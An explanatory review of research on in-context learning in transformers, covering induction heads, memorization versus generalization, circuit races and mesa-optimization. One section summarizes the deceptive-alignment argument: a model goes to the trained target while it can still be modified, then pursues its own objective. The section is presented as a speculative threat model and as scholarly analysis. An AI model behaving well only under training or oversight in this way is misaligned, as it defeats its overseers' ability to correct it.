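The two groups of heads were largely different, and induction heads resembled the recognition group much more than the learning group. In Llama-3-8B, the top tenth of induction heads ranked on average around the top fifth for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. So induction heads seem to help mainly by making the labels in the prompt more likely, and less by choosing between them. This fits Liu's finding that models stick to the labels they have seen, even nonsense ones.

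A high score does not establish that a "learning head" learns from the examples. With labels such as "positive" and "negative", a head could score well without using the examples, by passing on the sentiment that the model already recognizes in the query. The learning heads did pay more attention to the query than the other heads did. Yang and colleagues also removed heads and altered the labels. These tests provide better evidence than the scores alone, and they conclude from them that the two groups of heads control recognition and learning separately.

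Liu traced the same-label failure by patching Pythia-1B. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.05. Liu then replaced the outputs of attention layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a prompt that had the same query but correct labels. The probability rose to 0.43, close to the 0.44 that the correctly labeled prompt produced. Replacing the outputs of just four of the model's 128 heads produced 88% of the effect. However, zeroing the heads that most promoted "cat" didn't fix the failure and made the model worse on ordinary prompts.

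These patches show where the labels affect the answer, but not what the heads compute. Both runs had the same query, so the copied outputs could contain the answer "dog" rather than information about the task.

Liu also read out a prediction after each layer of Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, the prediction favored the right answer almost every time, whatever the labels. By the end of the later layers, this had fallen to 49% with balanced labels and to zero with eight "cat" labels. So the later layers turn many correct answers into wrong ones even on ordinary prompts, and the repeated label explains only part of the loss.

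### Which account explains which part?

The accounts mostly address different parts of the process. Suppose a prompt labels good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", and ends with a new review. To answer correctly, a model has to do at least four things:

- It has to represent whether each review is good or bad. This ability comes from training on text, and none of the accounts above tries to explain it.
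- It has to restrict its answer to "foo" and "bar". Induction heads and recognition heads explain a good deal of this, and it is also where Min and colleagues' results fit best.
- It has to connect "foo" with good reviews. Looser induction heads could do this by finding similar reviews and copying their labels. An implicit gradient step could too, but the evidence for one in language models is weak.
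- It has to carry the result to the last position and use it there. Function vectors show that models can do this with a compact description of a task, at least for familiar tasks.

The third step most resembles learning, and researchers understand it least. A prompt with ordinary labels hardly tests this step, because the model can often skip it and still give the right answer.

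## Can the training data show which algorithm a model will learn?

Researchers know exactly what data they used to train the small models in earlier sections, but that may not be enough to work out which algorithm the models learned. The data contain only sequences, and training rewards a network for predicting them well, whatever steps it uses.

Suppose every training prompt uses a slope of either 2 or 3. One network could store both slopes and use the examples to choose between them, while another could fit a slope by least squares. Without noise, both would answer every training prompt correctly after a single example. But given (1, 2.4) and (2, 4.8) with 3 as the query, the first would answer 6, because 2 is the closer stored slope, and the second would answer 7.2. No training prompt has a slope of 2.4, so the training loss is the same for both.

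### Reading a label or remembering it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed eight pictures, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth picture for the model to label. Every kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels, which the paper calls in-weights learning. In "bursty" prompts, the ninth picture's character also appeared three times among the examples, so the model could copy the label from there instead. Both strategies give the same answer on these prompts.

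Two tests distinguished the strategies. In the first, the prompt contained two characters that the model had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so the model could work out the query's label only from the examples. In the second, the query was a character from training that didn't appear among the examples, so the model had to remember its label.

Four features of the training data favoured in-context learning:

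- a larger share of bursty prompts;
- more kinds of character, from 100 up to 12,800, which made each one rarer;
- several possible labels for each character, with only one of them used within a prompt;
- more variation in how each character was drawn.

The last result surprised the researchers, because variation makes the task harder. It evidently hampered memorizing more than it hampered copying.

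In these experiments, models learned both strategies only when some characters were much more common than others, as words are in ordinary text. Otherwise, models that were good at one strategy were poor at the other. Chan and colleagues made a character's frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank, and models balanced the two strategies best at $\alpha=1$, roughly the value for natural languages. With 12,800 kinds of character, the most common then makes up about 10% of the pictures, and the 10,000th about one in 100,000. The models memorized the most common characters and could still use new labels from the prompt.

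The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than guessing on the in-context test, although they had the same training data and as many parameters as the transformers. LSTMs did learn in context on Xie and colleagues' synthetic text, so whether a network learns in context depends on the combination of data and architecture.

### In-context learning that fades

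Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports training runs of up to 50 million steps on similar prompts, all of them bursty. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change.

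Copying would have solved every training prompt, so it isn't obvious why the models stopped doing it. Singh and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that softmax attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong examples, which makes copying slightly less certain than memory. This difference would matter because the loss keeps falling as a model becomes more certain of answers it already gets right, from 0.01 nats when the correct label has a probability of 99% to 0.001 nats at 99.9%.

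The evidence is better that the two strategies compete for space inside the network. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider models, which have a larger residual stream. On data that only copying could solve, extra width didn't consistently help, so wider models weren't simply better at copying.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the fading within the training times tested, but the models then memorized little or nothing. Penalizing only the MLPs or only the part that processes the pictures also reduced the fading, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. This fits earlier evidence that MLPs store much of what a network memorizes.

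Making the models deeper didn't prevent the fading. Using more kinds of character postponed it, and so did moderately skewing their frequencies. Text has both properties, and the researchers think this may be why nobody had reported fading in language models. The fading also occurred when they replaced the pictures with token embeddings from LLaMA, but they didn't train a language model.

### How many tasks does a model need?

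In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model stores its training functions or fits a function to the examples in its prompt, using linear functions of eight inputs. They trained each model only on a fixed set of randomly drawn weight vectors, from a handful to about a million, and measured task diversity by the number of vectors in the set.

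They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor averages the stored vectors with weights

$$p_i\propto\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

where $w_i$ is a stored vector and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor has the original bell curve as its prior, so it is ridge regression.

With stored slopes of 2 and 3 and the paper's noise variance of 0.25, the two predictors give these answers on the earlier prompt:

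| Examples | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.4), (2, 4.8) | 6.36 | 6.86 |
| The same two, ten times each | 6.00 | 7.16 |

The noise-free answer is 7.2. With more examples, ridge regression gets closer to it, but the memorizing predictor assigns more probability to the wrong slope.

Transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the memorizing predictor. Those trained on more tasks came closer to ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor did.

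Raventós and colleagues trained models for longer or on larger batches without adding tasks, and found a threshold in the number of tasks. The extra training generally made models with 16,384 tasks or fewer more like the memorizing predictor, but it made models with 32,768 or more tasks more like ridge regression, even though they were still seeing the same finite set of tasks.

This is odd because the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite set of tasks. Someone who worked out the ideal predictor from the training data would always choose the memorizing predictor, and above the threshold they would be wrong about what the transformer learns.

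The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making the model wider or deeper raised it. Weight decay, another way of penalizing large weights, lowered the larger model's threshold but made its predictions worse.

Small models trained on too few tasks first approached ridge regression and then drifted back towards memorizing. For up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time at which they came closest to ridge regression grew as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Models trained on more tasks than the threshold did not drift back in two million steps.

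### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

The models that Edelman and colleagues trained to count had no fixed set of Markov chains to memorize. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues instead trained two-layer transformers on fixed sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains.

A model of such data can either identify which stored chain produced the sequence or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Either way, it can use how often each state occurs or how often each state follows another, which gives four predictors.

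For example, suppose training used only two chains with states A and B. One chain switches state 10% of the time and the other 90%. The table shows the probability that each predictor gives to B when the last state was A.

| Predictor | After A B A B A B A | After a long sequence from a new chain that switches 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from frequencies | 44% | 50% |
| Generalizing from transitions | 80% | 60% |
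| Memorizing from frequencies | 50% | 50% |
| Memorizing from transitions | 90% | 90% |

Memorizing from frequencies fails here because A and B are equally common in both stored chains, so the predictor averages the two chains. With most chains, the frequencies would give some clue. Memorizing from transitions works best on the training chains, since it needs only enough evidence to identify the right chain. On the new chain, it confidently gives the wrong probability, while generalizing from transitions gives the right one.

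Park and colleagues used two tests to identify the predictor. They shuffled the sequence, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the transition information. They also checked whether a model's predictions on new chains were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, as expected if the model had memorized the training chains.

The models memorized when trained on few chains, and generalized from transitions when trained on many chains for long enough. A model trained on 64 chains first generalized from frequencies and then from transitions, but after about 1,000 steps it slowly switched to memorizing. Park and colleagues argue that the same process explains the fading that Singh and colleagues found. Memorizing eventually gives a lower loss on the training data, so it gradually replaces the more general method.

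During such a switch, the model may be using more than one predictor. Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of the four predictors reproduced the models' outputs almost perfectly. In the table's example, a model that put 70% of the weight on generalizing from transitions and 30% on memorizing from transitions would give B a probability of 83%. They fitted the weights using only training chains, and the weights still predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

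Changing the network or the data moved the boundaries:

- A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, or 1,024, before it generalized from transitions. Park and colleagues think that wider models can memorize faster.
- When the chains had two states instead of ten, models almost never generalized from transitions, even with 2,048 chains.
- When each token also encoded the latest transition, models no longer went through a stage of memorizing from frequencies.

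### What the model does in each phase

The averages describe only outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the circuits behind the four predictors, again using two-layer transformers and chains of ten states. Each layer had attention followed by an MLP, and the residual stream held 64 numbers at each position.

They measured how strongly the first layer attended to the previous state, and how strongly the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. They also measured how widely each layer spread its attention. These measurements changed at the same points in training as the predictions.

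To trace the circuits, they treated the network as a graph in which each attention layer and MLP receives vectors from the earlier ones. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and recorded how much the predictions changed. With minor adjustments, models restricted to the important connections kept much of their performance.

| Phase | First attention layer | What happens next |
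|---|---|---|
| Generalizing from frequencies | Averages over the whole sequence | The first MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction |
| Memorizing from frequencies | Averages over the whole sequence | The MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
| Generalizing from transitions | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer finds earlier copies of the current state and reads what followed them |
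| Memorizing from transitions | Attends to the previous state | The second attention layer averages information about all pairs of neighbouring states, and the second MLP uses the average to retrieve a stored chain |

Generalizing from transitions uses the induction circuit described earlier. Memorizing from transitions uses a different mechanism, in which the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, the second attention layer averages these vectors, and the second MLP decodes the average. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector.

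The encoding has to be non-linear. If the vector for a pair were one vector for the first state plus another for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. For example, repeating A B and repeating A A B B both produce equal numbers of As and Bs, so their averages would be the same, even though A is always followed by B in the first sequence and only half the time in the second.

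Patching supports this account. Gibson and colleagues copied the second attention layer's output from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another's. The model then predicted with the first chain's transition probabilities. The current state reaches the second MLP by a separate route, so the copied vector carried information about the chain, and the model applied it to the current state in the second sequence. Results from linear decoders also suggested that the task vectors encode which stored chains are likely, rather than the transition counts.

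These task vectors resemble the function vectors found in language models, but here the researchers could also trace how the model computes the task vector from the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive because they didn't study language models.

### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains, the lower at about 94. Below 94, models go straight from generalizing from frequencies to memorizing. Above it, they abruptly form the induction circuit first.

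The researchers explain this threshold as a race. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing gets slower as their number rises. To see why an early lead matters, suppose the model mixes two circuits' predictions,

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b,$$

where $\vartheta$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. If circuit $a$ gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit $b$ does, training raises $\vartheta$. The gradient for circuit $b$ contains the factor $1-\vartheta$, so $b$ now learns more slowly. A circuit that would eventually make better predictions can therefore lose because it started late.

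The researchers tested the race explanation by changing the speed of each side. When they slowed the learning of the first layer's attention to the previous state, the threshold roughly doubled. The slowdown left the forward pass unchanged, so the network could still represent everything it could before. When they instead gave the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, memorizing became faster and the threshold rose about tenfold. Both interventions moved the threshold in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence for a race.

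How quickly the induction circuit forms depends partly on incidental features of the data. Averaged over the randomly drawn chains, the chance of returning to a state after two steps is 10.8%, compared with 10% if the states were independent. Because of this small excess, attending to the previous state improves the model's predictions even before the rest of the circuit exists. In a simplified attention-only model, the researchers removed the excess by redrawing the second-to-last state. Attention to the previous state then grew at first as the square of the training time, instead of in proportion to it. The excess only helps the circuit start to form, and the finished circuit doesn't use it.

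### A limit on storage

Above the lower threshold, the induction circuit may not last. As training continues, the model can still reduce its loss by memorizing the training chains, and it then gets worse on new ones. Because the set of chains is the same before and after this change, an observer can't use it to determine whether a given checkpoint generalizes or memorizes.

More chains lengthen the interval before memorizing takes over. Gibson and colleagues fitted its length as

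$$\Delta\tau\propto(K^*-K)^{-2},$$

where $K$ is the number of chains, and estimated the upper threshold $K^*$ at about 7,000. Leaving aside an offset in the fit, the wait with 6,000 chains would be 36 times as long as with 1,000. Above 7,000, the model should never switch.

No finite experiment can show that a model will never memorize, so this threshold is an extrapolation. In a separate measurement, the share of chains that the models memorized declined once there were more than about 256 chains. A straight line through those results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, which gives a similar threshold.

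Gibson and colleagues attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. Seven thousand chains with ten states have 630,000 free probabilities, while the architecture they describe has only about 91,000 weights. In a smaller model of the memorizing circuit, the main constraint was the MLP that turns the task vector into probabilities. Removing one of the MLP's hidden layers cut the threshold by a factor of ten, but adding a layer to the part that encodes the pairs made little difference.

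In the regression experiments, Raventós and colleagues' small models approached ridge regression before drifting back to memorizing, as models do between the two thresholds. Among these small models, the larger ones also needed more tasks before the drift stopped. The threshold Raventós and colleagues found therefore looks more like the upper one, although they didn't trace the circuits.

### Do data, training time and model size settle it together?

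One could reply that these experiments show only that the data alone do not determine the algorithm, and that the number of tasks, the length of training and the size of the model might together determine it.

A good deal of evidence from small models supports this. The phases form regular regions when researchers plot them against task diversity and training time. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they doubled the batch size or the number of steps. The three quantities predict the outcome well far from the boundaries between regions.

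Near a boundary, the training data do not show which algorithm a model will learn. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with different random seeds on 94 chains each. Some formed the induction circuit early, while others still hadn't formed it after 50,000 steps. The number of chains, the training time and the model size were the same in every run. The data could still explain part of the split if the seeds also changed which chains the models saw.

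Other details of training also matter. If the induction circuit were learned more slowly, a model trained on 150 chains would probably memorize instead of generalizing, even with the same size and data. Park and colleagues found that a different method of encoding positions greatly delayed generalizing from transitions. Weight decay changed the outcome in both the regression and the character experiments. The counterclaim therefore has to include the whole training recipe.

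With every detail fixed, including the random seed, the result is determined in principle. But then the surest way to find it is to run the training and examine the model. (A later section considers a theory, from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), that forecasts these transitions without using the weights.)

We can correctly forecast which predictor a model will learn and still not know which circuit will compute it. When Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to attend evenly to the whole sequence, the network could no longer form an induction circuit, but it still went through all four phases if its residual stream was large enough. A task vector of 100 numbers can hold all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain, so the circuit that usually memorizes can also generalize when the data is diverse enough.

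For language models, the first of the three quantities is unclear. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how best to divide a text corpus into tasks, so nobody can say which side of a threshold a language model is on. It could be on both sides at once, because some tasks are far more common in text than others. The transformers that Chan and colleagues trained on similarly skewed data memorized the labels of common characters and read those of new ones from the prompt.

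## Does a model that learns in context have an objective of its own?

If a model runs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, there are two optimizations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce one error, and the trained model reduces another each time it runs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this situation in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and argued that it could be dangerous because nobody chooses the second objective directly.

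"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is the base optimizer, and its loss or reward is the base objective. If training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective.

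The definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns a model's internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did. So behaviour alone can't show that a model is a mesa-optimizer, just as it can't show which regression algorithm a model runs.

### Why the second objective might matter

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a different strategy. It can use $f(x)$ of those bits to build a model that contributes $x$ bits of its own search in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

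$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. Suppose $P=1000$ and $f(x)=50x$. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made strategies work best and get 100 bits each. With 100 kinds, they would get only 10 bits each, while a model that does all the searching itself would supply 20. This is crude, but it loosely fits the finding that small transformers memorize a few training tasks and use a general procedure when there are many.

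The worry is that the mesa-objective may match the base objective in training but differ from it later. Suppose an agent is trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

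More informative data may not help, because training selects a model by its outputs. In another of their examples, an agent is rewarded for the light from a lamp, which always turns on ten seconds after the agent presses a button. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses acts exactly like one that maximizes light, so training does not favor either.

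The most serious case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. Suppose a model runs five times, and training can modify it after each of the first two. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the model's objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B at once, training will change its objective, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the remaining three runs. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this requires three things:

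- The model's objective extends across changes to its weights.
- The model represents the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and has some idea what that is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end.

They present all this as speculative. In 2019, they thought the closest existing things to mesa-optimizers were meta-learning systems such as RL², the recurrent networks mentioned in the first section.

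### Building an objective from a sequence

The regression models in earlier sections were trained on prompts already organized as examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest task, each item was a vector, produced by multiplying the previous one by a hidden matrix and adding noise. Each sequence had a new random matrix, so the model had to estimate the matrix from the items so far. In harder versions, the model saw only part of the underlying state, or the state changed non-linearly.

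In one dimension, the sequence might begin 1, 2, 4, which contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the running example. With 4 as the query, the right answer is 8. (The actual matrices preserved length, so their sequences didn't grow like this.)

The researchers propose that the model works in two steps. It first assembles neighbouring items into pairs, which defines an error to reduce:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2,$$

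where $s_t$ is the item at position $t$ and $\Phi$ is the estimate of the hidden matrix. Later layers then reduce this error and apply the estimate to the latest item.

The evidence for the first step is good. After the first layer, a linear probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the current position, and the attention patterns showed that the layer attended only to those two items. When the model saw only part of the state, the probe could recover several earlier items, as the theory predicts, because one partial view isn't enough to determine the full state. The first layer of an induction head also copies information about the previous item to the current position.

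The evidence for the second step is clearest in simplified models that used linear attention and received the pairs ready-made. The weights of a single trained layer matched one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer model, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200. But the resulting formula was hard to interpret as optimization, so the researchers used probes again.

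They looked for the next item, and for the current item multiplied by the inverse of a matrix like $X^\top X$. If we ignore a small penalty term, that matrix in the one-dimensional example is the sum of squares, 5, so the rescaled query is $4/5=0.8$. Multiplying 0.8 by the sum of products, 10, gives 8, so a model that has computed 0.8 can finish with a single gradient step. Probes for both quantities improved from layer to layer.

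Ordinary softmax transformers showed the same pattern. As the context grew, the errors of models with three and seven layers fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to match the models. Still, probe readings and similar average errors are only indirect evidence that the models run the algorithm.

A further test replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the items had enough dimensions, this made little difference except in the first layer. This is good evidence that these models don't simply find the most similar earlier item and copy what followed it, because such copying needs the softmax.

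### An objective that no longer fits

Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the trained transformers ordinary regression prompts, with alternating inputs and outputs. The models had never trained on such prompts, but their predictions improved with more examples.

They didn't reach the best possible answers, because they still paired every item with the next. If the running example is written as 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, this adds two false pairs, (2, 2) and (4, 3), to the two real examples. Least squares on all four gives a slope of $26/25$ and an answer of 3.12 instead of 6. More examples don't fully solve this. With random data like that in the experiment, the products from the false pairs average out to zero but the squares of their first items don't, so least squares on all the pairs would settle at half the right slope.

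The false pairs may also explain why a language model's error sometimes rises over the first few examples before it falls. Training a separator token to go between examples, while leaving all the other weights unchanged, improved the transformers' predictions considerably.

### Optimization by design

If transformers need several layers to approximate least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should do better. The researchers built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. A model with one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer had the lowest error of the models they tested. This fits their theory, but a least-squares solver would probably help on these tasks even if the original transformers were doing something else.

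*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to language models with a billion parameters. Each head keeps two running sums, the equivalents of the 10 and the 5 in the running example, and gradually reduces the weight of old data. It then solves for the best linear fit with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations. The solver can stop once its answer is accurate enough. With a suitable stopping rule, the model performed as well with an average of about 9 steps as with a fixed 30.

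The billion-parameter MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. It was better early in a text and worse later. With 100 examples in the prompt, it scored 10.1% on unscrambling words, against 7.0% for the transformer, but it was worse at translation. On tasks that required finding information in the prompt, it scored 41.8%, against 52.3% for the transformer.

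MesaNet's designers chose the squared error and the solver, but training determines which vectors serve as inputs and targets, so each head fits something different. Von Oswald and colleagues say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. This network certainly optimizes internally, yet no single head's objective is a goal of the whole model. If we found a least-squares solver inside an ordinary transformer, we would likewise learn little about any goal the transformer has.

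### Learning from rewards

A goal should be easier to recognize in a model that acts and receives rewards. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded all their attempts, from clumsy to skilled. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the learner keeps improving, a good prediction has to be slightly better than the recent actions in the prompt. The researchers then let the transformer act in new tasks with its weights fixed.

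The transformer improved by trial and error in every task. In Dark Room, the agent had 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid, and the goal stayed in the same place between episodes. A harder task hid a key and a door, whose positions can be combined in 6,561 ways, and the transformer did nearly as well as possible after training on fewer than 2,000 of them. It also needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to learn.

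A much simpler rule could explain most of this. If an earlier episode in the prompt earned a reward, the agent returns to where that happened, and otherwise it wanders. In Dark Room, a single success reveals everything there is to learn. The same rule works for unseen combinations of key and door, since the agent only has to remember two places. It also explains why the transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. The comparison with expert data doesn't exclude this explanation, because experts nearly always succeed, so their histories contain little about what to do after a failure.

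The rule fits one experiment less well. In a game with ten arms, the better arms were odd-numbered in 95% of the training tasks and even-numbered in 95% of the test tasks. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. It probably had to compare how often different arms gave a reward, which is real learning from reward. But a short counting rule could do this too, and the transformer had seen some training tasks where the better arms were even-numbered.

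Researchers could distinguish a reward-maximizing procedure from the simpler rule in Dark Room by putting a small reward in one place and a larger one elsewhere. A model following the simpler rule would keep returning to whichever reward it found first.

### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of reinforcement learning in Llama 3 70B, which had learned from text. They focused on the temporal-difference error, the gap between what an action turned out to be worth and its previous estimate:

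$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose going left has an estimated value of 0 and earns no reward now, but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is 9. A learner that corrects half the error would raise the estimate for going left to 4.5.

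The model made two choices in each episode of a game, and only the second could earn a reward. It often found the best strategy, and its choices fit a learning algorithm that used temporal-difference errors better than one that used only immediate rewards.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. That accounts for only about a third of the variation, and choosing the best match from many features inflates the correlation. Interventions gave better evidence. Setting the best-matching feature to zero made the model play significantly worse and made its choices less like those of the fitted learner. Doing the same to the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the model's choices less like the learner's.

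The feature matters for the task, but Demircan and colleagues didn't trace the circuit that produces it, and they trained separate autoencoders for each task. A general surprise signal might produce some of the same results.

Even if the model does use temporal-difference learning, it may not have an objective of its own, because the prompt had instructed it to maximize reward. Similar features also appeared in a task without rewards, where the model predicted a random walk through a network of named places. Removing one of these features lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. In that task, temporal-difference errors would help the model learn which places tend to follow which, even though it had no outcome to pursue.

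### Is this mesa-optimization?

The case for the label starts from the original definition, in which Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters for ones that score well. A transformer that improves an estimate of $\Phi$ over several layers does the same on a small scale, without being programmed to. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* presents its models as a concrete toy example of mesa-optimization and adds that more work is needed outside controlled settings.

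One difficulty is that the model may not represent an objective at all. A single gradient step from zero is consistent with more than one objective. The MesaNet paper derives linear attention from a loss other than squared error, one that rewards large products of prediction and target. In the running example, one step of size 0.2 on either loss gives a slope of 2. A second step would distinguish them, leaving the slope at 2 on the squared error but raising it to 4 on the other loss. An exact formula for least squares raises a different problem, since it minimizes the error without searching. The label therefore fits best where a model visibly improves an estimate over several layers, and it adds little to the description of a single layer.

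The inner objective can differ from the training objective, and it did in the regression prompts with false pairs. In training, every neighbouring pair was informative, so fitting all of them also gave good predictions. On the new prompts this no longer worked, but the models still fitted every pair. As in the red doors case, a competent procedure was aimed at something that matched the base objective only in training. Here the only consequence was a worse regression, which a separator token largely fixed.

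The strongest reason to doubt that the original worry applies to these models is that their objectives cover so little. The squared error concerns numbers already in the prompt, and the estimate disappears when the run ends. Reducing that error gives a model no reason to influence later prompts or changes to its weights, so the first condition for deceptive alignment isn't met. The models that learn from reward do affect what they see next, but an objective limited to rewards in the current context is enough to explain their results. However, none of these experiments looked for an objective that extends beyond the current context. Such an objective could be stored in the weights and return in every run, and a probe for regression errors wouldn't find it.

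## Does knowing the algorithm help to predict behaviour?

There is a good case that knowing the algorithm doesn't help to predict behaviour. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* very accurately predicts the outputs of small transformers through almost all of their training without using their weights. The researchers need two formulas for what a model might compute and a third for how much the model relies on each.

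### Forecasts without the weights

The first two formulas are the memorizing and generalizing predictors, as in the earlier experiments on task diversity. In the simplest of three settings, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball from the balls drawn so far.

Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After six red balls and four blue ones, the memorizing predictor gives the first urn a high probability and gives red a 76% chance. The generalizing predictor adds one to each count and gives red 7/12, or 58%. According to the theory, the transformer's answer is a weighted average of the two. If the memorizing predictor has a weight of 30%, the answer is 64%.

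The weight on memorizing is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(L_G-L_M)-\log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ measure their complexity. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which usually fits the training data better. An ideal Bayesian would gain evidence in proportion to $N$, but networks learn less from each successive step, so the formula raises $N$ to a power below 1. The second term gives the simpler predictor an advantage at the start of training. The memorizing predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

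Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that computes the predictor. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. This left three numbers to fit, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.5, $\gamma(L_G-L_M)$ be 0.1 and the complexity term be 20. After 10,000 steps, $\eta$ is −10, and memorizing has a weight of less than 0.01%. After 40,000 steps the weights are equal, and after 90,000 steps, memorizing has a weight of more than 99.99%. Doubling the complexity term to 40 would delay equal weights until step 160,000, so generalization would last four times as long.

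The other two settings were linear regression and classification. In classification, the memorizing predictor looks up the query among the training items, and the generalizing predictor copies the label of a similar item in the prompt. The researchers varied the network width, prompt length and problem size, and fitted the formula on 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity. On average, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the regression models' outputs and agreed with the classification models 92% of the time. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97.

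Park and colleagues also matched their models closely using weighted averages of predictors, but they fitted new weights for each combination of training amount and number of tasks. Doing the same for one of the configurations here would often require more than 900 fitted numbers instead of three.

The formula also forecasts when generalization will fade. Setting $\eta=0$ gives

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^\beta-K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,(L_G-L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

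the step at which memorizing takes over. The researchers tested this on urns, with some runs as long as 10 million steps. The time to fading grew faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two transitions departed from the forecast because the models moved towards memorizing more slowly than expected.

These results cast doubt on the diversity threshold of Raventós and colleagues, above which a model should never drift towards memorizing. The new models kept moving closer to the memorizing predictor relative to the generalizing one, even at high diversity. Models above the threshold might therefore still end up memorizing, but only after very long training. But if there are so many tasks that the two predictors have almost the same loss, $N^*$ grows without limit.

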